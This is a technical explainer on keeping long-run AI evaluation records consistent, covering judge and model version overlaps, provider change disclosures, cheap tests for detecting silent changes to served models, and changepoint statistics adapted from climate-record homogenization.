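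A change in a judge can affect some answers more than others, much as a new weather instrument can affect readings more in some seasons than in others. If a judge starts giving its top mark only to flawless answers, the scores of good answers will fall and those of bad answers will hardly change. An overlap between the old and new judge therefore needs answers of every kind and quality, and the number of answers matters more than the number of months.

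For a judge that passes or fails each answer, the number is easy to estimate. Let both judges score the same n answers, and let d be the share on which they disagree. Then

**standard error of the judge offset ≈ √(d / n)**

If both judges score the same answers and disagree on 10% of them, 1,000 answers give a standard error of one percentage point on the offset between the judges, and 4,000 give half a point. If each judge scored a separate batch, and about 70% of answers passed, one-point precision would take 4,200 answers per judge. A tester who wants a separate offset for each of five kinds of question, with the same one-point precision, needs 1,000 shared answers of each kind.

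At 500 new answers a week, 1,000 answers take two weeks to collect and 4,000 take eight. A tester with stored answers can have both judges score them in a day. Running the judges together on live answers for at least one full week is still worthwhile, because performance can vary with the hour and the day of the week.

An overlap between two versions of the tested model measures how much the model's behaviour changed. When a tester moves from GPT-4.1 to its successor, the change in scores reflects a real difference in behaviour, so nobody should adjust it away as they would the effect of a new measuring instrument. Running both versions under the same judge, rubric and prompt format isolates that difference. OpenAI similarly advises its customers to send representative requests to both models and compare the outputs before switching.

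The old version's retirement date sets the upper limit. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and in recent cases it has given little more. It notified users of Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026 and will retire the model on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but it gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without stating a reason in the notice.

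WMO's schedule could not work here. The snapshot of Claude Opus 4.1 dated 5 August 2025 retired on 5 August 2026, so a one-year overlap would have filled the entire period before its retirement. If the judge is a Claude model, a tester who waits for the retirement notice has about eight weeks, just enough for the 4,000 live answers in the example above. It is safer to start the overlap as soon as a suitable successor appears. Published dates make planning easier. Anthropic lists the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, and OpenAI's API returns a shutdown date for models that have one, which the harness can check every day.

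Some models remain available on other hosts after their developer retires them. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. But a host may add its own content filters, as Microsoft's Azure does for OpenAI's models, or run the model at a different numerical precision. Moving to another host is therefore also a change to log, and it needs its own overlap period while both versions are still running.

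Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again at some point. Until it does, most outsiders will only be able to study a retired model through stored answers.

### Why providers' notices cannot fill the log

The tester can log changes to the prompt format and the harness from their own notes. For changes to the model, or to any judge behind an API, the tester depends partly on what the provider discloses, which is limited. In their August 2026 scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies on 29 questions about what they disclose about the models they serve through their own APIs. On average, the companies earned 44% of the available points.

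| What the provider discloses | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Public release notes or changelog | 8 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes, marked as such in the release notes | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog that software can read | 2 of 9 |

Abraham and Bucknall found that changelogs cover new models and prices in detail but often leave out changes in how an existing model behaves. Only three or four of the nine providers document such changes for individual versions (the paper gives both numbers). So the lack of an announcement on the date of a breakpoint is weak evidence that the model stayed the same.

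The companies disclose even less about their chatbots. Seven companies run one, and none discloses which dated snapshot is in use at a given time. Only Mistral lists changes to its chatbot's models in its developer changelog. A tester who tracks a chatbot through its website can therefore log little more than the model's marketing name.

The provider's pages can also change. To see what companies had disclosed earlier, Abraham and Bucknall had to use Internet Archive copies from one, three, six and twelve months before. A tester can avoid relying on the archive by saving the changelog and the deprecation page once a week.

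One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little. The scorecard also measures only what the companies disclose, so finding out how many changes they made without announcing them requires testing the services themselves.

Such tests may conflict with a provider's terms. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either by name or through broader clauses about competing products. Cohere's terms prohibit using its service for benchmarking. A tester should read the provider's terms before starting a record meant to run for years.

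### Detecting a change without a judge

A tester can check the served model for changes without scoring any answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one token of output (a word or part of a word) per request. Before choosing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually between 5 and 20. For example, a log probability of −0.69 corresponds to a probability of 50%.

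These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token. If an update lowers the probability of the most likely word from 67% to 60%, the visible answer will usually stay the same, but the log probability moves from −0.40 to −0.51. The numbers also fluctuate a little when nothing has changed, because the server processes requests in varying groups and on different chips. The method therefore compares averages:

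1. The tester sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token of output with its log probabilities. They repeat this ten times, say, and do the same again on a later date.
2. The harness lists every token that appeared in any of the twenty replies. If a token is missing from a reply, it must have ranked below those shown, so the harness gives it the lowest value in that reply.
3. For each token, the harness averages the log probability over the ten earlier replies and, separately, over the ten later ones.
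4. It takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is the distance S.
5. It shuffles the twenty replies into two random groups of ten and computes S again, many times over. The share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

In symbols, with k tokens on the list and a₁ and a₂ as a token's average log probability before and after,

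**S = (1/k) × Σ |a₁ − a₂|**

Suppose the list has three tokens whose averages go from −0.40, −1.60 and −2.90 to −0.52, −1.45 and −2.93. The differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so S is 0.10. Whether that is large depends on the noise, which the permutation test in step 5 measures from the replies. If the model did not change, the dates on the replies are arbitrary labels, and randomly shuffled groups will often be as far apart as the real ones. If it did change, almost no shuffle will produce groups that far apart.

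The choice of prompt makes little difference. Chauvin and colleagues tried prompts of up to 33 tokens and found that the longest did only about one percentage point better than the single-letter prompt "x" at telling changed models from unchanged ones. Fine-tuning and similar changes usually alter weights throughout a model, so they affect even its output for a single letter.

### How sensitive and how cheap it is

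To test the method on models with known changes, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered copies of each of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 290. They fine-tuned some copies for between 1 and 512 steps, training either all the weights or, with LoRA, a small set of added weights. In other copies, they deleted a fraction of the weights or added random noise to them.

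The team compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing, which uses longer samples of text, and with a quiz of 100 algebra questions. It scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen comparison of the original model with an altered one gives a larger distance than a randomly chosen comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

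| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Log-probability tracking's clearest advantage is its lower price, since the quiz comes close on overall AUC and the intervals overlap. The gap in sensitivity is wider for very small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the quiz needed one in sixteen to be deleted and model equality testing needed half. It also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. None of the methods did well with LoRA, which changed the weights far less over the same number of steps.

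One request an hour costs $0.14 a year at the prices the team assumed for GPT-4.1. At that rate, ten samples take ten hours to collect, so the test can't date a change to the minute. Collecting ten samples every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, still far less than running almost any test set daily.

The TinyChange benchmark includes only changes to the weights of fairly small models. It doesn't include new system prompts or lower numerical precision, two of the changes that providers are most likely to make. The team expects the method to detect those too, but the benchmark doesn't show how reliably.

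### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sampled 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour. The project ran for more than four months and produced 42.8 years of data, summed across all endpoints.

The alarm rule was much stricter than the permutation test. Every hour, the software computed S between two neighbouring windows of 24 samples. It kept a running mean and standard deviation of S over 100 samples, and reported a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean and greater than 1.0. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities have changed by a typical factor of 2.7, which on the logarithmic scale is ten times the distance in the example above. The team chose such strict thresholds because it had no independent list of real changes to check its alarms against.

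The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or one per endpoint every 14 months, compared with roughly one every 20 years for European temperature records. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same service, so the number of separate changes may be slightly lower.

OpenAI, xAI and Azure had 3 alarms in 11.3 years of data, and the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years. All 34 were for open-weight models, which people might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the original. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no alarms in 6.9 years of data, but this is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 a year, and a change too small to reach the threshold would not have triggered an alarm.

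Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. So the 37 are best read as unexplained shifts large enough that noise is an unlikely cause. The number of smaller changes the rule missed is unknown, and the sensitivity measured on TinyChange does not apply to an alarm rule this strict.

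Limited access is the main practical obstacle. Of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. A provider can also change the conditions of access without warning. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This change made the test more expensive and is another event for testers to log.

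### When the API returns only text

Model equality testing needs no log probabilities. It comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, who wanted to know whether companies hosting Meta's Llama models were serving the same thing that Meta had released. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a reference and from the service. The software then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the matches. The distance is

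**similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between them**

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 12, the distance between the sources is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. A permutation test can again show whether a distance of that size could be due to chance.

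In simulations, Gao and colleagues detected models with reduced precision or hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4% of trials. They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024 and flagged the 11 that differed from Meta's weights at both full and half precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

In a long-run record, the reference can be an earlier sample from the same service. A tester who saves ten answers to each of 25 prompts in the first week can compare new answers with them whenever the scores jump. The test costs too much to run hourly, and its low AUC on TinyChange suggests that it will miss small updates, but it works with almost any service that returns text.

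A cheaper method is to find prompts for which two tokens are tied as the model's most likely output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these border inputs. At temperature 0, a model should always pick its most likely token, but when two are tied, rounding and small fluctuations on the server can lead it to pick either one. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model picks the same token every time.

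The team proved that this makes border inputs especially useful at low temperatures. As the temperature falls, the signal from a small change to the weights shrinks towards zero relative to the noise if one token is clearly ahead. If two or more tokens are tied for the lead, it grows without limit for almost any such change.

During setup, the harness sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps five whose answers vary. It then sends each of the five 50 times and records how often each token appears. Later checks need only three answers per prompt. A single prompt would be unreliable, because an unchanged model that is evenly split between two tokens will give three matching answers one time in four. All five prompts would give matching answers by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

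On nine models altered with TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, close to log-probability tracking, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At the same price, the best text-only alternative, a version of model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers had stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints had such a change. The host's own notes explained one of them: on 29 January 2026, Together AI had begun redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A separate entry, about redirecting DeepSeek-V3 to a newer version, may explain two more, though those occurred at other hosts. The remaining five have no known cause.

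The method needs border inputs, which the team found for 73% to 78% of the 131 endpoints it searched, depending on how hard it looked. The method also needs control of the temperature, which Anthropic no longer allows for its recent models. A tester tracking one of those models has to use a method that works with the default settings, such as model equality testing.

### A dated change of unknown importance

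Each of these tests can date a change in the served model without showing whether any behaviour that matters has changed. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with differences in accuracy on a set of programming tasks. The distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps (R² = 0.392). One version of Llama wrote incorrect code and another wrote nonsense, so the distance between them was large even though both failed almost every task.

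A change made for one purpose can also set off an alarm in a test of something else. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code, their test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. An update meant to improve programming may likewise set off an alarm for a tester who tracks medical explanations, even if those explanations are as good as before. One of the 37 alarms seems to reflect an even more superficial change. The names of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a change in how the software splits text into tokens.

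The lack of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. It warns that a passed test covers only the samples examined and does not certify that the service is honest. One-token tests could also miss a provider shortening answers by adjusting when the model stops, since this might leave the first token unchanged.

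Faults that affect only some requests are especially easy to miss. Suppose an API that returns log probabilities had a fault as widespread as Anthropic's 2025 routing error at its worst, when it affected 16% of requests. About four of the 24 samples in a window would then come from the wrong servers. To move the average by 1.0, those samples would have to differ from the normal ones by more than 6 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 500 in probability, so the alarm would probably not go off.

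## Finding breakpoints in a series of scores

To tell whether a model's scores have shifted, a tester has to look for breaks in the scores themselves, which vary a little even when nothing has changed.

### The smallest break that 1,000 answers can show

When a model passes a share p of n unrelated questions, the standard error of its pass rate is

**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

A pass rate of 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. If the tester draws new questions for the next run, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of 2.0 points.

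A test at the usual 5% level counts a difference as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Noise shrinks the measured difference as often as it enlarges it, so the test misses a true break of exactly that size half the time. The formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, implies that a break must be 2.8 standard errors in size for the test to find it 80% of the time. This size is called the minimum detectable effect, and it is 5.7 points for two runs on new questions.

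Reusing the same questions makes the test more sensitive, because a difference in scores can no longer come from one set being easier than the other. Only the questions whose result changed between the runs add noise. If they are a share d of the n questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n), the same formula as for two judges scoring the same answers.

| Two runs of 1,000 answers each | Standard error of the difference | Smallest break found 80% of the time |
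|---|---|---|
| New questions each time | 2.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Same questions, 20% of results change | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Same questions, 10% of results change | 1.0 point | 2.8 points |

The middle row is a reasonable first guess for d, and a tester can measure it by running the harness twice on the same day. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons between open models and found that pairing their results question by question cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns against a common mistake, which is to multiply the output of the calculators G*Power or pwr by one minus the correlation between the paired results. When that correlation is 0.3, this gives 515 questions for telling a pass rate of 65% from one of 60%, but a tester needs 1,028.

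Asking each question several times and averaging the results also reduces noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to a model answering the same question differently on each try. In paired comparisons between models, the noise from varying answers was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging over repeated answers lowered it to between 2 and 4.

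If the tester only wants to know whether the service changed on this particular set of questions, only the second kind of noise matters. Collecting four answers per question then halves the smallest detectable break, from 4.0 points to 2.0 in the middle row. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce the noise instead, because that also changes the behaviour under test.

A claim about a skill in general needs more caution, because a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together. When Miller accounted for this on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

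A long record makes smaller breaks detectable because it contains many runs. With eight runs before a known date and eight after it, the smallest detectable break in the middle row falls from 4.0 points to 1.4.

### The standard normal homogeneity test

Often the tester doesn't know the date. The standard normal homogeneity test, which Hans Alexandersson introduced for climate records in 1986, checks every possible one:

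1. Subtract the record's overall mean from each score and divide by the overall standard deviation.
2. For each date k, average the first k standardized scores and, separately, the n − k later ones. Then compute **T(k) = k × (mean before)² + (n − k) × (mean after)²**.
3. Take the largest T(k) and compare it with a critical value, which depends on the length of the record.

If the record has no break, both means stay close to zero, and so does T. Because the means are squared, T increases whether the scores rise or fall. The weights k and n − k give more influence to the mean computed from more scores.

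Suppose a record has 20 weekly scores. The first 12 average 70, the last 8 average 66, and the overall standard deviation is 2.4. The overall mean is 68.4, so the first 12 weeks lie 1.6 points above it on average, or 0.667 standard deviations. The last 8 lie 2.4 points below it, or exactly 1 standard deviation. At the break,

**T(12) = 12 × 0.667² + 8 × 1² = 5.3 + 8 = 13.3**

The 5% critical value for 20 scores is about 7, so the test detects a break after week 12. Anyone can check this value by generating 20 random normal numbers many thousands of times and finding the level that the largest T exceeds in 5% of the trials. The example is realistic for a 1,000-question test, because the scores within each period vary by about 1.4 points, roughly what sampling noise alone would produce.

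Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, chose this test for an algorithm that compares US weather stations in pairs, because earlier studies had found it especially accurate at locating a step.

Another common statistic, CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up the scores' deviations from the overall mean up to date k and divides the total by the standard deviation times √n. In the example it peaks at 1.79 after week 12. *Good Practices and Common Pitfalls in Climate Time Series Changepoint Techniques* (Lund, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2023) gives 1.36 as the 5% value for long records. Squaring the CUSUM statistic, then dividing by the share of scores up to k and by the share after it, gives T(k). Near either end of the record one of those shares is small, which makes T large. The homogeneity test therefore detects a break in the last few weeks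 better than CUSUM does, but its false breaks also tend to fall there.

### Why a logged date needs less evidence

The critical value of 7 allows for the fact that the test searches 19 possible dates and keeps the most extreme result, which is often fairly large by chance. If a date is taken from the change log in advance, the tester computes only one T(k), and the 5% critical value falls to about 3.8. With the same standard deviation as in the example, a drop after week 12 would have to reach 2.9 points to count as a break if the date was found by searching, but only 2.1 points if it came from the log.

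Lund and colleagues say that thresholds that ignore the search for a breakpoint are common in the climate literature and often lead to unjustified conclusions. People who track AI models can easily make the same mistake. Someone notices a dip on a chart, runs an ordinary test at that date and reports the p-value, even though they chose the date by looking over the whole record. Tracking many measures makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent records that contain no breaks, testing each at the 5% level will report at least one break about 40% of the time.

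A tester can also combine the log and the search in one analysis. *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times* (Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi, 2015) uses a Bayesian method that gives every month a prior probability of being a break. By default, this is about 0.4%, or one break in 20 years, for a month with no entry in the station's log, and about 2% for a month with an entry. The method then looks for the set of breaks that best combines fit to the data with prior probability. On the scale of T, odds five times as high lower the evidence needed by roughly 2 × ln 5, or 3.2, which is almost the same as the gap between 7 and 3.8.

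Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated temperature records, each 50 years long with three breaks. The log listed one of the real breaks and three dates with no break. When the breaks were equal to one standard deviation of the noise, the method placed the logged break in the right month in 58.8% of the records, compared with 15.4% without the log. It did not report more breaks at the three misleading dates.

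Most of this gain seems to come from better dating, since the average number of breaks found hardly changed, from 2.61 without the log to 2.65 with it. In real maximum temperatures from Tuscaloosa, Alabama, the method also found two breaks with or without the log, but using the log moved them from March 1957 and January 1990 to November 1956 and May 1987, when the station's instruments had changed.

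The default probabilities would not suit an AI service. Chauvin and colleagues monitored endpoints hourly and flagged about one large change per endpoint every 14 months, which suggests a prior of about 1 in 60 for an ordinary week. The prior should be far higher for a week with a logged change of model or judge.

### Several breaks in one record

The homogeneity test assumes at most one break. The simplest extension to several breaks is recursive splitting, also called binary segmentation. The tester splits the record at the largest T(k), tests each part separately, and repeats this until no part has a significant break.

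Searching for breakpoints one at a time can fail when two breaks cancel out. If a provider introduces a bug and fixes it six weeks later, the scores fall and then recover. The averages before and after any single split are then close, so the first test may detect no break and the search stops.

Penalized fitting avoids this by considering all the breaks together. It minimizes

**misfit + penalty × number of breaks**

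Every extra break improves the fit at least a little, so a break is kept only if the improvement is larger than a set penalty. Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common choice, the penalty per break is 2 × ln n, or 6.0 for a record of 20 scores. In the example above, the break after week 12 improves the fit by more than 20, so it stays. Under the Akaike criterion, the penalty is only 4 per break whatever the length of the record, and Lund and colleagues advise against using it because it finds too many breaks.

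Lund and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 simulated series of 500 values, with three breaks in alternating directions, each as large as one standard deviation of the noise. Penalized fitting with BIC found the right number of breaks in 92.3% of the series. Recursive splitting did so in 72.4% and found fewer than two breaks in 25.9%.

Menne and Williams nevertheless use recursive splitting, but after each new split their algorithm checks whether the earlier ones are still needed and merges the segments on either side of any that aren't. They argue that this can come close to the power of an optimal search and gives few false breaks without an analyst's help. The simulations by Lund and colleagues used recursive splitting without merging, so they don't show how much of the gap remains when merging is added.

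Penalized fitting is difficult because there are so many possible sets of breaks. Twenty scores allow 524,288, and each further score doubles the number. PELT (pruned exact linear time), an algorithm that Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley published in 2012, finds the best set without trying them all. It moves through the record one date at a time and stores the lowest total cost up to each date. At each new date it only has to search for the best position of the latest break, because the best solution before that break is already stored. It also permanently discards a candidate date once a later break is certain to do at least as well. PELT takes well under a second on a record of a few hundred scores.

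Lund and colleagues warn that fast algorithms of this kind often assume the noise on one date is unrelated to the noise on the next. Wrong assumptions about the noise can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

### False breaks from trends and autocorrelation

In an autocorrelated series, neighbouring values resemble each other. A warm year, for example, is more likely to follow another warm year. The series can therefore stay above its long-term average for years and then below it for years, which looks like a break even if the underlying level never changed.

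Lund and colleagues show how much this matters with the annual temperatures of central England from 1900 to 2020. They tested the same 121 numbers for a break under three sets of assumptions:

| Assumptions about the series without a break | p-value | Break in 1988? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant level, independent years | below 0.000001 | Yes |
| Constant level, autocorrelated years | 0.31 | No |
| Steady trend, autocorrelated years | 0.04 | Yes, barely |

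The correlation between one year and the next was 0.425, so 121 years contain only about as much information about the average as 49 independent years. To correct for this, Lund and colleagues predict each value from the one before and test only the prediction errors, a step called prewhitening. But a real break also raises this correlation, which fell to 0.252 when they allowed for a break in 1988. Prewhitening with the higher figure can therefore hide a real break.

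A trend can also be mistaken for a series of breaks. Lund and colleagues fitted a constant level with breaks to the September extent of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021 and found four breaks, arranged like a staircase. When they added a steady decline of 0.05 million square kilometres a year to the model, all four disappeared.

In AI records, the noise should be almost independent from week to week if the harness collects fresh answers each time. But testers can create autocorrelation by smoothing the scores. Neighbouring values of a four-week moving average share three of their four weeks, which gives them a correlation of 0.75, so anyone looking for breaks should use the raw scores. Scores may also trend upward if a provider often updates the model behind an alias and each update brings a gain too small to detect. A test that assumes a constant level would then report one large break somewhere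 in the middle.

### Daily and weekly cycles

A cycle in the model's performance would also produce autocorrelation. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* describes a search for one in a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, the model answered the same multiple-choice question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours. The 6,930 answers, scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, averaged 0.632 and showed no upward or downward trend.

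The team then used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves of different lengths. Six waves exceeded the threshold for significance, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. None had a period of 24 hours, which the team attributes to a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. Together the six waves accounted for 20.3% of the variation in the ten-answer averages and for swings of up to 0.139. The team suggests that providers save computation at busy times, but it did not test this.

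The evidence for these cycles is weaker than it appears. The analysis tested about 88 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so around four would pass by chance. The averages also varied barely more than they would have without a cycle. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten should have a variance of 0.260² / 10, or about 0.0068, and the paper's figures imply an actual variance of about 0.0069. All the answers were also to a single question.

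Guarding against cycles is still sensible because it takes almost no extra effort. The paper recommends collecting data over a full week or several, at even intervals, at least once a day and ideally every hour. A tester with 1,000 questions a week can send about six an hour instead of all of them on Monday morning. If the tester sends each question at the same hour and weekday every week, any regular cycle cancels out in comparisons between weeks. Recording the time of each answer also lets the tester date a break within the week.

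Changes to the test schedule belong in the change log. If swings of 0.139 between hours were real, moving a test from a high-scoring hour to a low-scoring one could lower the score by about 14 points out of 100 even if the service stayed the same.

### Watching a live record

The methods above are for analyzing a finished record, and their 5% error rate applies to one analysis of it. People who depend on the model want to know about a drop within days or weeks, so they repeat the analysis whenever a new score arrives.

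Repeating an ordinary test in this way produces many false alarms. If a tester compares each new week with a well-established baseline at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Retesting all the data so far each week raises the error rate more slowly, because the tests share data, but the rate keeps rising as long as testing continues. Rolling z-tests, which compare a recent window of scores with earlier ones, had a measured false-alarm rate of 75%.

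The live version of CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total of how far the scores have fallen short of a baseline. Each week it adds the new shortfall, subtracts a small allowance for noise, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

**new total = max(0, old total + baseline − score − allowance)**

For example, the baseline might be 70, with weekly noise of 1.4 points, an allowance of 0.7 and an alarm limit of 7. If scores drop to 66 and stay there, the running total of shortfalls beyond the allowance grows by 3.3 a week and passes the limit in the third week. A single week at 66 adds only 3.3, and the total then tends to shrink back to zero.

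With these settings, a record without any change would give a false alarm about once every 930 weeks (18 years) on average, if the tester knows the baseline exactly. A baseline estimated from 12 weeks has a standard error of 0.4 points, and if the estimate is too high by that much, false alarms come about once every two years.

The Page–Hinkley test is a variant that compares each score with the average of all scores so far, so it doesn't need a fixed baseline. But after a break, the average gradually moves towards the new level, and the test may miss the break if the total doesn't reach the limit first.

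Both methods will give a false alarm if they run for long enough. An anytime-valid test keeps the probability of ever giving a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5%, however often the tester looks. Many such tests rely on an e-process, which works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the money doesn't grow on average. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the tester can reject the claim at the 5% level if the balance reaches $20.

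For example, a tester can compare an old and a new answer to each question and look only at the questions where one passed and the other failed. If the model hasn't changed, a change in either direction is equally likely. The tester multiplies the balance by 1.2 when the result went from pass to fail and by 0.8 when it went from fail to pass. The two multipliers average to 1, so the bet is fair. After 60 changes for the worse and 40 for the better, the balance is 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or $7.50. This result would be significant in an ordinary one-time test (p = 0.046), but the e-process continues. At 65 to 35, the balance is $57 and the alarm goes off.

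The tester can use each old answer in only one comparison. Otherwise, a first run that happened to go well would make the model look worse in every later comparison. The tester therefore needs to save several sets of answers at the start.

The guarantee also usually requires more data. On a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, Kotawala found that an anytime-valid test needed 2.15 times as many questions as a single ordinary test with the same power. The anytime-valid test can still finish sooner in some cases. For a true difference of 2.4 points, the ordinary test needed 2,362 questions, while simulated e-processes reached their threshold after about 1,000 to 5,000.

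E-processes can also be slow to detect a late break. In the betting example, the balance shrinks by about 2% with each changed result while the model stays the same. After 300 such results, it has fallen to about a fifth of a cent and must recover that loss before it can reach $20. Splitting the initial dollar into parts and starting a new bet with one part each month limits the loss and preserves the guarantee.

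These alarms go off some time after the break, three weeks after it in the CUSUM example. The tester can then estimate when the change happened by running the homogeneity test or a penalized fit on the whole record.

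## Comparing records to find which component changed

A tester who has dated a breakpoint can narrow down its cause by checking whether other records have a breakpoint on the same date. Climatologists call this relative homogenization and apply it to the difference series between a station and a nearby reference.

Domonkos (2021), in *Combination of using pairwise comparisons and composite reference series*, splits each reading into the region's climate (U), the effect of the station itself (V) and passing local weather, which acts as noise (e). For two stations A and B in the same region, subtraction gives

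**[U + V(A) + e(A)] − [U + V(B) + e(B)] = V(A) − V(B) + e(A) − e(B)**

Subtracting one weather station's temperature record from another's removes the climate they share. A hot summer raises both records, so it doesn't appear in the difference, but a new thermometer that reads half a degree high at one station shifts the difference by half a degree.

Subtraction also reduces the noise if the two records rise and fall together closely enough. If they have equal variance and a correlation of r, the variance of their difference is 2 × (1 − r) times that of either record. The difference is therefore less noisy when r is above 0.5, and at r = 0.8 its variance is 60% lower. Menne and Williams compared US weather stations with their 100 nearest neighbours and found correlations of at least 0.8 in 90% of cases.

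But the reference series can also have artifacts. Averaging several neighbours reduces their effect. Li and colleagues averaged three nearby stations to analyse Tuscaloosa, so a false jump of 0.6 °C at one of the three would move the difference series by only 0.2 °C. An analyst who trusted the reference would still look for the cause of that 0.2 °C shift at Tuscaloosa.

### The pairwise algorithm

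Menne and Williams avoid averaging. Their algorithm compares each station with its neighbours one at a time, and works out from the pattern of breaks which station changed:

1. Choose neighbours. The algorithm ranks the 100 nearest stations by how closely their month-to-month changes match those of the station under test. A past artifact hardly disturbs this ranking, because a jump affects only one monthly change. The algorithm keeps 40 stations and swaps some of them, if necessary, so that at least seven have data for every month.
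2. Test the difference series. It subtracts each neighbour's record from the station's and applies the standard normal homogeneity test, with repeated splitting and merging to find several breaks.
3. Check for trends. A slow drift between two stations can look like a step. Around each apparent break, the algorithm therefore fits a flat line, a slope, a step, a step on a slope, and a step where the slope also changes. It keeps the shape with the best BIC score and drops the break if that shape has no step.
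4. Count which station recurs in the breaks. Each break in a difference series counts against both stations. The algorithm assigns the break to the station with the highest count for that date, takes the matching counts off its neighbours, and repeats this until no count is above one.
5. Date the break. Different pairs give slightly different dates for the same event, especially if the break is small. The algorithm merges dates whose margins of error overlap. It then uses the date of a documented change if the station's history has one in that range, and otherwise the most common date.
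6. Estimate the size. Every neighbour with no break of its own for 24 months on either side provides one estimate, and the algorithm takes the median. It needs at least three estimates, and they have to agree well enough on the direction of the change.

The algorithm uses the count in step 4 to attribute a break to a station. Suppose station A gets a new thermometer and its neighbours B, C and D stay the same. Only the differences that include A (A − B, A − C and A − D) break on that date, so A has a count of three and the others have one each. Once the algorithm has assigned the break to A, it reduces the other counts to zero.

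The algorithm found two significant breaks in the maximum temperatures from Chula Vista, California. Both matched documented station moves, one in January 1982 and the other in April 1985.

### How often the algorithm raises a false alarm

Menne and Williams tested the algorithm on 1,000 simulated networks of 21 stations, each with 100 years of monthly data and up to ten sudden steps. It found 67% of the steps, and 6.8% of those it reported were false. Most of the steps it missed were smaller than half a standard deviation. When the simulations also included gradual drifts, it found the same share of steps, but 19.7% of those it reported were false. The algorithm often reported the start or end of a drift as a step, and it could hardly distinguish a drift of less than two years from a step.

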